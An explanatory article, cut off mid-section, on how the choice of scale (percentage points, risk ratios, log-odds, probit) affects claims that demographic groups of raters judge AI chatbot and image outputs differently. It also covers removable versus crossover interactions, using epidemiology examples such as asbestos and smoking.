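# Whether group differences in AI preference data depend on the scale of measurement

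## What it means for groups to judge AI outputs differently

Companies that build chatbots and image generators pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater may mark a reply as safe or unsafe, score it for harm, or pick the better of two replies. Developers use these judgments, usually called preference data, to train new models and test finished ones.

Many research teams also record who the raters are, and they have found that groups often judge the same outputs differently. Some of their claims are about a gap between groups, such as women giving an image a higher harm score than men do. Others are about how groups react as the content gets worse, such as one group's judgments changing more than another's. Claims about reactions depend far more on the units of measurement than claims about gaps do.

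### Labels, ratings and choices

Safety labels are the simplest kind of preference data. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After the researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, 104 remained, all in the United States, and each had judged every conversation. For each one, they answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combines those answers into one label per rater and conversation. The label is "unsafe" if any answer is unsafe, "unsure" if no answer is unsafe but at least one is "unsure", and "safe" otherwise.

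Ordinal ratings let people express degree. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), 630 people rated about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). When asked how harmful they themselves found an image, women gave an average rating of 1.08 and men 0.85. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used a finer scale. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rated chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. Kirk and colleagues note that ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

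In a pairwise choice, a rater sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected such choices from 23,404 people in the US and the UK, who talked to two anonymous models at once. They ranked 28 models using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a skill score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. Rankings varied most by age, with a model's rank in an age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

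Developers have reason to care which groups supply the feedback, because it affects how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gathered ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and further trained seven language models on one group's feedback at a time. Another language model scored the results. Text from models trained on women's feedback was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than text from models trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about 5 points higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and with feedback from White raters than from Black raters. These modest differences came only from changing who did the rating.

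Group differences also matter for fairness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment, aims to bring "a broader set of voices into alignment", though it does not recommend that developers steer models towards any and all preferences. *Whose View of Safety?*, which presents a newer set of image ratings, calls demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints". If developers are to use demographics to recruit raters and weight their answers, they need to know which reported group differences are real.

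### One conversation on several scales

Homan and colleagues open with a conversation in which a person typed "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%).

The gap is easiest to state as a difference between probabilities, 69.6% minus 36.0%, or about 34 percentage points. This is the probability scale, also called the additive scale. It is useful because differences convert directly into numbers of people. Among 100 raters from each group, we would expect about 34 more Black raters than White raters to object.

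The risk ratio, a term from epidemiology, is one probability divided by the other. Here it is 1.93, so Black raters were nearly twice as likely to answer "unsafe". A ratio can make a small difference look large, and it depends on which answer is counted. Petrova and colleagues found that raters aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and raters aged 55 and over in 12.5%. They describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but it is also a rise of 2.8 percentage points, or a 3% fall in the share of comparisons with a winner.

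The odds of a judgment are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not, or p/(1−p) if p is the probability of giving it. Nine White raters said unsafe and 16 did not, so their odds are 9/16, or 0.56. For Black raters the odds are 16/7, or 2.29. The odds ratio is therefore 4.06, but Black raters were only 1.93 times as likely to say unsafe, which is the risk ratio. An odds ratio is further from 1 than the corresponding risk ratio, and the two are close only when the judgment is rare in both groups.

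Researchers still use odds because their logarithm is convenient. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at a probability of one half, and logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes/no answers, adds up its effects on that scale. The results are then reported as percentages. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure comes from a log-odds coefficient of −0.197, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.821 for giving a higher toxicity rating, so the 18% is a reduction in the odds, not in the average toxicity rating. The gap in percentage points depends on the baseline rate, which is how often the comparison group gives the judgment. With the rest of the model held fixed, if half of women agreed that a response was toxic, an odds ratio of 0.821 would put men at 45%, a gap of 5 points. If only a tenth of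 women agreed, men would be at 8.4%, a gap of 1.6 points.

A latent scale assumes that each rater forms an impression of how unsafe a conversation is, somewhere on an unobserved continuous line, and says "unsafe" when the impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary around their expected value, and this variation is the noise. A link function converts a group's expected position on the line into a probability of saying "unsafe". If the noise follows a bell curve, the link is called probit. If it follows the similar logistic curve, the link is called logit, and positions on the line are log-odds. With a probit link and a shared threshold, the expected impression of this conversation is 0.36 units below the threshold for White raters and 0.51 units above it for Black raters. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise, since the line has no natural unit.

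The skill numbers in a Bradley-Terry model are positions on a latent scale too. In its basic form, without ties, the log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their skills. A model with a one-unit lead wins 73% of contests, and one with a two-unit lead wins 88%, so the first unit adds 23 percentage points to an even chance of winning and the second adds only 15.

| Scale | White raters | Black raters | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
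|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 36.0% | 69.6% | 33.6 points | 7 to 60 points |
| Risk ratio | | | 1.93 | 1.07 to 3.48 |
| Odds ratio | odds 0.56 | odds 2.29 | 4.06 | 1.2 to 13.6 |
| Log-odds | −0.58 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 0.20 to 2.61 |
| Latent scale (probit) | −0.36 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.13 to 1.61 |

The intervals, which come from the usual large-sample formulas, are very wide. With 25 people in one group and 23 in the other, the data fit a gap of 7 points about as well as a gap of 60. Every interval barely excludes "no difference". The estimate also probably overstates the typical gap, because Homan and colleagues chose this conversation from hundreds to illustrate disagreement.

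Subtracting the White and Black raters from the counts leaves 56 people, most of them Asian or Latine, of whom 36 (64%) said unsafe. That is close to the figure for Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence makes Black raters sensitive to a mention of lynching, and that may well be true, but on this conversation White raters are the group that differs from the rest of the pool.

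The gap could change the official label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) remark in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, their later version of the study, that the "correct" answer might depend on the racial make-up of the rater pool. In a pool of only Black and White raters who answer at these rates, a majority says unsafe once Black raters make up more than about 42%.

For all the variety in the table, every row agrees on the direction. This has to be so. A yes/no label gives one proportion per group, and an order-preserving scale is one on which a larger proportion always gets a larger number. If 69.6% is more than 36%, then its logarithm, its odds, its log-odds and its probit value are all larger as well, and so is the result of any other rule that keeps the order. A researcher who reports that Black raters were more likely than White raters to call this conversation unsafe may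 be wrong about the wider population, but no change of scale will turn the claim around. (Ratings with several steps lack this guarantee, because their averages can change order.)

### From a gap to a difference between gaps

Statisticians call a simple difference between groups a main effect. In an interaction, the size of one factor's effect differs between groups, as when group B reacts more strongly to severity than group A. Homan and colleagues report an interaction of this kind, with Indigenous raters more sensitive than White raters to a conversation's degree of harm.

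To check such a claim one needs four numbers: how often each group says unsafe about mild conversations and how often about severe ones. Write g for the chosen scale. The interaction is then

[g(B, severe) − g(B, mild)] − [g(A, severe) − g(A, mild)],

which is a difference between two differences. An order-preserving scale keeps the four numbers in order. It does not keep the distances between them, and the interaction compares distances.

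Suppose, with invented figures, that group A's rate rises from 10% for mild content to 20% for severe content, while group B's rises from 40% to 55%. Group B reacts more strongly in percentage points, with an increase of 15 against group A's 10. Group A reacts more strongly in risk ratios (2 against 1.4) and in odds ratios (2.25 against 1.83). All of these calculations are correct, and more raters would not settle which group reacts more strongly.

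Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define an interaction as a failure of separate effects to add up. Whether effects add up depends on the scale, and for yes/no outcomes the analyst has to choose "some function of the probability" as that scale. Berrington de González and Cox warn that the word "interaction" is misleading, because a statistical interaction need not correspond to anything in the underlying biology. Likewise, an interaction in preference data need not correspond to anything in the psychology of the raters.

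The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows the effect by simulating 1,000 observations in which two factors have additive effects on the logarithm of the outcome. With the same data, the interaction between the factors is not significant in a regression for the logarithm (p = 0.57) but is significant in a regression for the outcome itself. This interaction is called removable because an order-preserving change of scale, here taking the logarithm, makes it disappear.

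Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If a factor raises one group's outcome and lowers another's, it does so on every order-preserving scale. Berrington de González and Cox make this point about a treatment that helps men on average and harms women. This pattern is called a crossover interaction, and preference data may contain some. In the rankings of Petrova and colleagues, Mistral's magistral-medium model comes first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while Google's gemini-2.5-pro comes first among the older group. Replacing the Google model with the Mistral one therefore pleases the younger raters and displeases the older ones. The ranks are estimates with some error, but if the reversal is real, no order-preserving change to the scale of skill can remove it.

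### What "artifact" can mean

People who doubt a reported group difference often call it an artifact, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Some people who call a group difference an artifact mean that it is absent from the data, or small enough to be explained by chance. Rastogi and colleagues list among their main findings that Gen Z raters are more likely to flag images as unsafe. Yet when raters scored how harmful they themselves found an image, Gen Z averaged 0.97 and Gen X 0.96, and the probability that a Gen Z rater gives the higher score is 0.503, barely above chance. Larger samples and more careful reading correct this kind of artifact.

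Others accept that the numbers differ but object that the size or even the sign of the difference depends on the scale. The invented figures for groups A and B are an example. The term "scale artifact" is best kept for a group difference that exists only because of the scale used to measure it. Collecting more data would give more precise estimates of the four probabilities, but it would not resolve the disagreement between scales.

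A difference between groups may also reflect how people use the response format rather than what they think of the output. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. In their model, an item has a true severity, each rater perceives that severity in a personal way, and a separate response function gives the probability that the rater's score reaches a given step of the scale. Two raters can perceive the same harm but score it differently because one has a lower threshold or avoids the ends of the scale. Mishra and colleagues call it essential to "disentangle scale use from actual response" to severity.

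Yes/no labels also have this problem. In the DICES data, one "unsafe" answer among 16 marks the whole conversation as unsafe, so a small difference in how readily people answer "unsafe" can produce a large difference in labels. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of a stray "unsafe" answer on each question, 28% of harmless conversations would be labeled unsafe. At 5%, it would be 56%. The same mechanism applies to real answers, but these figures exaggerate its effect because real answers are not independent.

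Some evidence suggests that scale use varies little between demographic groups. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) used an interactive slider to measure how far apart survey respondents place neighbouring answer categories. Standard demographic traits did not strongly predict these distances. More educated respondents put the lowest categories slightly closer together, but that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study concerns subjective survey questions in general, not AI outputs, and it may have missed small effects.

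Chance is a weak explanation for the gap between groups in their ratings of the lynching-tree conversation, although the sample is small and the example was hand-picked. The choice of scale cannot explain the direction of the gap. Different response habits could still explain it, because a single label from each rater cannot show whether one group saw more danger or had a lower threshold for reporting it.

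Claims about how groups react to severity, however, can depend on the choice of scale. Developers would use these claims to decide whose feedback matters most for the worst content. Which of them hold on any scale a reasonable analyst might choose, and which hold only on the scale the researchers happened to use?

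## How a change of scale creates, removes or reverses an interaction

On a 100-kilometre trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 km/h instead of 60 saves about 14. The driver speeds up by 10 km/h in both cases, so the starting speed and the effect of speeding up do not interact on the scale of speed, but they interact strongly on the scale of travel time. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) takes this example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus.

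For a fixed distance, travel time can be calculated from speed and speed from travel time, but the relation between them is a curve, so equal differences in speed become unequal differences in travel time. The relation between a rater's impression of harm and the probability of an "unsafe" label is also a curve. This is enough to produce an interaction between group and severity in the label probabilities even when there is none in the raters' impressions.

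### From a latent scale to percentages

Suppose that the effects of severity and group simply add up on the latent scale. Let X stand for severity and Z for group, and let the probability of an "unsafe" label be

p = F(a + bX + cZ),

where F is the link function. Severity has the same effect, b, in every group. The formula has no product term (a term that multiplies X by Z), so there is no interaction on the latent scale.

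Now treat X and Z as continuous for a moment. When severity increases slightly, p changes at the rate b·F′(a + bX + cZ), where F′ is the steepness of the curve at that point. To find out how this rate differs between groups, differentiate again, this time with respect to Z:

∂²p/∂X∂Z = b·c·F″(a + bX + cZ).

F″ is the rate at which the curve's steepness changes. The product is zero if severity has no effect (b = 0), if the groups do not differ (c = 0), or if the curve has no bend at that point. The logit and probit curves are without a bend only at their middle, where p is 50%. Everywhere else, a model without an interaction on the latent scale has one on the probability scale.

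The formula also gives the direction of the interaction. If b and c are positive, severity raises the rate of "unsafe" labels, and the group with the larger Z has the higher baseline rate. Below 50% the curve steepens (F″ is positive), so that group's rate rises by more percentage points than the other group's as severity increases, while above 50% the curve flattens and its rate rises by fewer.

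With two groups and two levels of severity, the interaction in percentage points is the sum of this derivative over the whole range between the levels, so positive and negative parts can cancel. For example, if one group goes from 20% to 40% and the other from 60% to 80%, both gain 20 points and both odds ratios are 2.67. The parts cancel here because the four rates are symmetric around 50%, which is seldom true of real data.

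Thresholds explain the flattening. If the impressions of a group of raters form a bell curve along the latent line, more severe content moves the whole curve towards "unsafe" by some distance. The raters who change their answer are those who were below the threshold by less than that distance. There are many of them when the curve is centered close to the threshold, and few when nearly everyone is far below it or already past it.

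The numbers can be large. In this table, severe content raises the log-odds of an "unsafe" label by 1.5 in every group.

| Baseline rate (mild content) | Rate for severe content | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 14 points |
| 20% | 53% | 33 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

All five groups react equally to severity on the latent scale, but comparing them in percentage points gives conflicting results. The 20% group, which objects to mild content more often than the 5% group, appears to react more than twice as strongly to severity. The 95% group objects to mild content more often than the 50% group but gains only about an eighth as many points.

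Average ratings have a similar problem, because a rating scale has a bottom and a top. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list bounded scales with floor and ceiling effects among the cases where a scaling decision can make an interaction appear or disappear. The image ratings of Rastogi and colleagues averaged about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is close enough to the floor for this to matter.

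### One example on four scales

Suppose, again with invented figures, that group A labels 10% of benign outputs and 30% of severe outputs as unsafe, while group B labels 30% and 60%. Which group reacts more strongly to severity?

| Scale | Change in group A | Change in group B | Stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20 points | 30 points | B |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 2 | A |
| Log-odds (logit link) | 1.35 | 1.25 | A |
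| Latent scale with a probit link | 0.757 | 0.778 | B, barely |

As expected, differences and ratios disagree, because group B starts from a rate three times as high as group A's, so a given number of points is a smaller multiple for B. The disagreement between logit and probit is more awkward, because analysts usually treat the two as interchangeable. Both are symmetric S-shaped curves and are almost proportional to each other in the middle. A rate of 60% is 0.405 units from the midpoint on the logit scale and 0.253 on the probit scale, a ratio of 1.60. At 30% the ratio is 1.62. But the logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and at 10% the ratio is 1.71. Relative to the probit scale, the logit scale therefore stretches the step from 10% to 30%, which only group A takes, a little more than the step from 30% to 60%.

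Each scale predicts a different rate for severe outputs in group B if B had reacted exactly as A did. Adding A's 20-point increase to B's baseline rate gives 50%. Moving B by the same probit distance as A gives 59.2%, applying A's odds ratio gives 62.3%, and tripling B's baseline rate, as A's tripled, gives 90%. B's actual rate of 60% is higher than the probability and probit scales predict and lower than the log-odds and risk ratio scales predict.

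Since 60% lies between 59.2% and 62.3%, some curve between probit and logit must remove the interaction. Student's t distribution, which has adjustable tails, removes it at about 23 degrees of freedom, where it looks almost the same as the bell curve.

With 1,000 independent labels for each of the four rates, neither the logit nor the probit interaction would be distinguishable from zero. With the same rates and 100,000 labels for each, both interactions would be statistically significant, in opposite directions. Geneticists already face this problem when they look for interactions between genes and environments in databases of very many people. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) states that if effects are additive on one scale, any nonlinear change of scale will induce interactions, given enough statistical power. As preference datasets grow, researchers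 should expect to find more significant interactions of this kind.

### Why some scale must show an interaction

The conflict between differences and ratios follows from algebra. Write p₀₀ for group A's rate on benign outputs, p₁₀ for A's rate on severe outputs, p₀₁ for B's rate on benign outputs and p₁₁ for B's rate on severe outputs. All four are above zero. The interaction in percentage points is

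I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

There is no interaction in risk ratios when p₁₁/p₀₁ equals p₁₀/p₀₀, or in other words when p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ is zero. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that, for any four numbers,

p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = p₀₀·I − (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀).

Suppose there is no interaction in differences, so I = 0. The right-hand side is then minus the product of the effect of severity in group A and the gap between the groups on benign outputs. If both factors matter, neither quantity is zero, so their product is not zero and there must be an interaction in ratios. Conversely, if there is no interaction in ratios, p₀₀·I must equal that nonzero product, so there is an interaction in differences.

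VanderWeele and Knol (2014) conclude in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that reporting an interaction on some scale is "relatively uninteresting", because it means only that both factors have some effect. A researcher who finds effects of both group and severity in preference data will therefore always find an interaction between the two by trying both differences and ratios. The finding is informative only if the researcher had a reason to pick that scale. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use.

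The same equation limits how the two scales can disagree. Let severity raise the rate in group A, and let B be the group with the higher baseline rate. The product at the end of the equation is then positive, and two inequalities follow:

- If I ≤ 0, then p₁₁/p₀₁ < p₁₀/p₀₀. When group B gains no more points than A, it has the smaller risk ratio.
- If p₁₁/p₀₁ ≥ p₁₀/p₀₀, then I > 0. When group B has at least as large a risk ratio as A, it gains more points.

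Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, prove both inequalities for factors that raise the risk of a disease, and show that they extend to any number of such factors. So when the two scales conflict, the group with the higher baseline rate always has the larger increase in percentage points, and the other group has the larger risk ratio. If the group that objects more often to benign content has the larger risk ratio, it therefore also has the larger increase in percentage points.

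Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, express every rate as a multiple of the lowest one and draw the values where the two scales disagree as a band on a graph. In the example, the lowest rate is 10%, and A's rate on severe outputs and B's rate on benign outputs are both 3 times that. B's rate on severe outputs would be 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 times the lowest rate if the effects added up, and 3 × 3 = 9 times if they multiplied. The two scales disagree for any value between 5 and 9, and the actual value is 6. Whitcomb and Naimi note that if risks really do add up, an interaction in ratios is "strictly a mathematical artifact", but they warn that one cannot tell from the data whether risks do add up.

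### The interaction continuum

The Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele orders these cases along what he calls the interaction continuum. In his lecture slides for *Interaction Analysis* (2023), he fixes three of the four rates at 10%, 20% and 40% and lowers the fourth. In a labeling example with the same fixed rates, group A calls 10% of mild outputs and 40% of severe outputs unsafe, group B calls 20% of mild outputs unsafe, and only B's rate for severe outputs varies.

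| B's rate for severe outputs | Larger change in points | Larger risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | B | B |
| Exactly 80% | B | Equal |
| Between 50% and 80% | B | A |
| Exactly 50% | Equal | A |
| Between 40% and 50% | A | A |
| Between 20% and 40% | A; B now objects less often than A to severe outputs | A |
| Below 20% | Severity lowers B's rate and raises A's | Severity lowers B's rate and raises A's |

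For any B rate between 50% and 80%, which group shows the larger effect depends on whether the researcher subtracts or divides. VanderWeele concludes that an effect is unambiguously larger in one group only if the two scales agree.

VanderWeele's rule works well for diseases, but it is too weak for preference data, where the judgment being studied is often common. Suppose group A's rate of "unsafe" labels rises from 30% to 60% and group B's from 70% to 90%. A has the larger change in points (30 against 20) and the larger risk ratio (2 against 1.29), so by the rule A reacts more strongly. But B has the larger odds ratio (3.86 against 3.5).

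This happens because the odds also depend on the share of people who answer "safe". An odds ratio is the risk ratio for "unsafe" divided by the risk ratio for "safe". The risk ratio for "safe" is 0.57 in group A, where the share of "safe" labels falls from 70% to 40%, and 0.33 in group B, where it falls from 30% to 10%. People who study AI ratings have to account for this change, which epidemiologists can usually ignore when a disease is rare because the share of healthy people barely changes.

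A stricter check uses the risk ratios for both answers. If one group shows both the larger proportional rise in "unsafe" labels and the larger proportional fall in "safe" labels, it also has the larger change in log-odds. The same group has the larger change in percentage points and on the probit scale. This follows from its larger rise in "unsafe" if it has the higher baseline rate, and from its larger fall in "safe" if it has the lower one. In VanderWeele's example, this check widens the disputed range slightly, to between 46.7% and 80%.

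### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Differences, ratios, log-odds and probit are only a few of the possible scales. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) asked which conclusions would hold if a researcher knew only that the scale preserved order. The example used four made-up recall rates from a memory experiment, in which recall fell faster under one condition than under another. Loftus related these rates to the quality of the information in memory using four curves. Two curves kept the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it. Loftus concluded that a difference in recall rates could not by itself support a claim about the speed of forgetting.

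In a table of two groups and two levels of severity, a change of scale can remove an interaction if two things hold. Severity raises the rate in both groups or lowers it in both, and the same group has the higher rate for both mild and severe content.

If severity raises the rate in both groups, and group B has the higher rate at both levels of severity, a change of scale can remove the interaction without changing the order of the four rates. On the new scale, A's rate for mild content, which is the lowest, has the value 0. A's rate for severe content can have any positive value s, and B's rate for mild content any positive value t, as long as those two stay in their original order. B's rate for severe content, which is the highest, has the value s + t. Since s + t is larger than both s and t, all four rates keep their order. Severity now adds s in group A and (s + t) − t = s in group B,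 so there is no interaction on the new scale.

In the example, group A's rates are 10% and 30%, and group B's are 30% and 60%. A scale that turns 10%, 30% and 60% into 0, 1 and 2 removes the interaction, because each group then changes by 1. Turning them into 0, 1 and 1.5 would make A the more reactive group, and turning them into 0, 1 and 3 would make B more reactive.

A change of scale cannot remove a crossover interaction, where severity raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Loftus points out that one must look for a crossover with each factor in turn on the horizontal axis, because the lines may cross in only one of the two graphs.

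If severity raises the objection rate in both groups, and group A's rate starts below group B's and ends above it, then A reacts more strongly to severity on every order-preserving scale. Suppose A's rate rises from 20% for mild content to 60% for severe content, while B's rises from 30% to 50%. Every such scale keeps the range from 30% to 50% inside the range from 20% to 60%, so A's increase is always larger. The lines cross on a graph with severity on the horizontal axis, but they don't cross on a graph with the groups on that axis, because severity raises both rates.

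Equivalently, an interaction is removable exactly when it is smaller than both of the other effects in a two-by-two table, the average effect of severity and the average gap between the groups. The interaction is taken here as half the difference between the groups' reactions to severity. In the example with rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 60%, the average effect and the average gap are both 25 points and the interaction is 5 points, so it is removable. One group's reaction is the average effect of severity plus the interaction, and the other's is the average minus the interaction, so the two reactions have the same sign as long as the interaction is smaller than the average. The same reasoning applies to the gap between the groups. *Buy three but get only two* (2014) expands on Loftus and argues that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable.

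That result also applies to gaps. When A's rates are 20% and 60% and B's are 30% and 50%, the smallest effect is the average gap between the groups, which is zero in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, B has the higher average. Because the groups cross over, changing the scale can't remove the interaction, but it can change which group is higher on average.

If severity has an effect in one group and exactly none in the other, no order-preserving scale can remove the interaction, because a zero effect stays zero on every such scale. VanderWeele calls this a "pure" interaction and counts it as independent of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer the label "borderline nonremovable", because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Their caution is right, especially near 0% and 100%. Suppose severity raises group A's rate from 50% to 67% and group B's from 98% to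 99%. In a study of ordinary size, researchers would detect an effect in A but not in B, even though the odds roughly double in both groups.

Knowing something about the curve can justify a conclusion about an interaction even when some change of scale could remove it. Loftus found that curves that bend in only one direction allow firm conclusions about more patterns than order alone does. S-shaped curves generally don't help, because they bend one way in the lower half and the other way in the upper half, but they do help if all four rates are on the same side of the middle. Suppose group A's rate rises from 10% to 30% and B's from 20% to 38%. All the rates are below 50%, where the logit and probit curves are getting steeper, so each additional percentage point corresponds to a smaller latent distance. B gains fewer points than A and starts from a higher rate, so B reacts less on any latent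 scale whose curve gets steeper all the way to 50%. A scale that removes this interaction exists, but its curve would have to bend the other way in this range.

A scale that removes an interaction may be mathematically possible without being one a reasonable analyst would use. In the continuum example, if B's rate for severe outputs is 45%, A reacts more strongly on all the familiar scales. Removing the interaction would require a scale on which the distance from 40% to 45% equals the distance from 10% to 20%. Nobody would choose such a scale without a specific theory of how raters respond. The interaction with rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 60% is much weaker evidence, because switching between two standard links reverses it.

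Researchers who study groups have often overlooked this problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, a journal that routinely publishes comparisons of younger and older people. They found 66 significant two-by-two interactions and classified only four as nonremovable. None of the articles cited Loftus. Wagenmakers and colleagues also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, graphs of interactions with a conclusion about the underlying mental process, and asked whether they agreed with the conclusion. Only four people recognized that a change of scale could remove the removable interaction.

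The survey does not show that the other 62 claims were false. Many were borderline cases, and a removable interaction may still reflect a real difference in the underlying process. The problem arises in interpreting the measurement. One article in the volume reported that recall improved more over repeated tests in young adults than in older ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues observe that this is true of the proportion recalled, but that readers can easily take it as a statement about the ability to recall. Readers could make the same mistake with a claim that one group of raters is "more sensitive" to severe harm, if the evidence for it is a larger rise in the percentage of "unsafe" labels.

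## Epidemiologists on additive and multiplicative scales

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, usually explain the problem of scale with the example of lung cancer, which both cigarette smoke and asbestos can cause. Hammond and colleagues compared lung cancer deaths among 17,800 asbestos workers and 73,763 workers without asbestos exposure. In *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, Thompson and Zhao (2023) rebuilt a dataset that closely matches the published death rates. VanderWeele and Knol take their example from Hilt and colleagues (1986), who reported higher risks.

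| Lung cancers (Hilt) or lung cancer deaths (Hammond) per 100,000 | No asbestos | Asbestos | Increase | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, non-smokers | 11.3 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 4.8 |
| Hammond, smokers | 121.1 | 601.9 | 480.8 | 5.0 |
| Hilt, non-smokers | 110 | 670 | 560 | 6.1 |
| Hilt, smokers | 950 | 4,500 | 3,550 | 4.7 |

In the Hammond data, asbestos adds 481 deaths per 100,000 smokers and 43 per 100,000 non-smokers, but it multiplies the risk by about 5 in both groups. When Thompson and Zhao tested for an interaction, the p-value was 0.0001 for risk differences and 0.96 for risk ratios. Both p-values are approximate because Thompson and Zhao had to assume how many of the workers smoked. In the Hilt data, the interaction reverses direction between the two scales. Asbestos adds six times as many cases among smokers as among non-smokers, but its risk ratio is smaller among smokers.

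Smoking makes asbestos more dangerous if danger means extra cancers, but not if it means the factor by which asbestos multiplies the risk. Epidemiologists have offered several reasons for preferring one meaning to the other, and some apply to AI ratings better than others.

### Where a change helps the most people

Kenneth Rothman, Sander Greenland and other epidemiologists have long argued that risk differences matter most for public health. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate the argument with a scarce drug. Suppose the drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in people with another. With 100 doses, doctors could cure three extra people in the first group or five in the second. If they chose the group with the higher risk ratio, they would treat the first (2.5 versus 2.25) and cure two fewer people.

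Ratios can also be falsely reassuring. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same factor in women with and without factor V Leiden, an inherited mutation. But women with the mutation start from a risk about seven times as high, so the pill causes many more clots per thousand women in that group. A woman who saw only the ratio might wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when she decides whether to take the pill.

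Most epidemiologists accept this argument, within its limits. In a recent review, *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) also call the additive scale more relevant to medical care and public health. However, the argument is about how to allocate limited help. It gives no reason to think that risks add up in the body, and the differences hold only for populations with similar baseline rates.

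AI developers face similar decisions. In the earlier invented example, group A calls 10% of benign outputs and 30% of severe outputs unsafe, and group B calls 30% and 60% unsafe. Suppose a developer has a filter that replaces severe outputs with benign ones, but can offer it to only one group at first. For every 100 people who would have seen a severe output, the filter prevents 20 objections in group A and 30 in group B. Group B should get it first, even though severe content triples the objection rate in group A and only doubles it in group B.

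Percentage points are the right measure for this decision if the raters represent the users and the developer wants fewer people to object. Equal shifts on a latent scale can produce unequal rises in percentage points, so the extra 10 points do not show that people in group B perceive severity more sharply.

### Sufficient causes

Besides showing where to intervene, an additive interaction can sometimes show that two exposures belong to the same sufficient cause. In Rothman's framework, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable. If smoke and asbestos belong to the same one, some people will get cancer if exposed to both but not if exposed to only one. VanderWeele and Knol call this a sufficient cause interaction.

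Nobody can observe the same person under all these conditions, but the four risks can still prove that some people get the disease only when exposed to both factors. The risk is p₁₁ with both factors, p₁₀ with only the first, p₀₁ with only the second, and p₀₀ with neither. Everyone who gets the disease with both factors would also get it with the first alone, would get it with the second alone, or needs both. So p₁₁ cannot be larger than p₁₀ + p₀₁ plus the share of people who need both. If p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ is positive, at least that share of the population needs both. In the Hammond data, the difference is 601.9 − 121.1 − 54.6, or about 426 people per 100,000.

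The test becomes easier to pass if neither factor ever prevents the disease, which is called monotonicity. People who would get the disease with neither factor would then also get it with either one, so the sum p₁₀ + p₀₁ counts them twice. Adding p₀₀ back corrects this and gives the ordinary additive interaction, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. A positive additive interaction therefore proves a sufficient cause interaction only under monotonicity. Both versions of the test also require no confounding, meaning that no other difference between the exposed and unexposed explains their risks. A failed test does not prove that nobody needs both factors to get the disease.

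Many studies publish only ratios. For these, Rothman introduced the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, which is the additive interaction divided by p₀₀:

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1.

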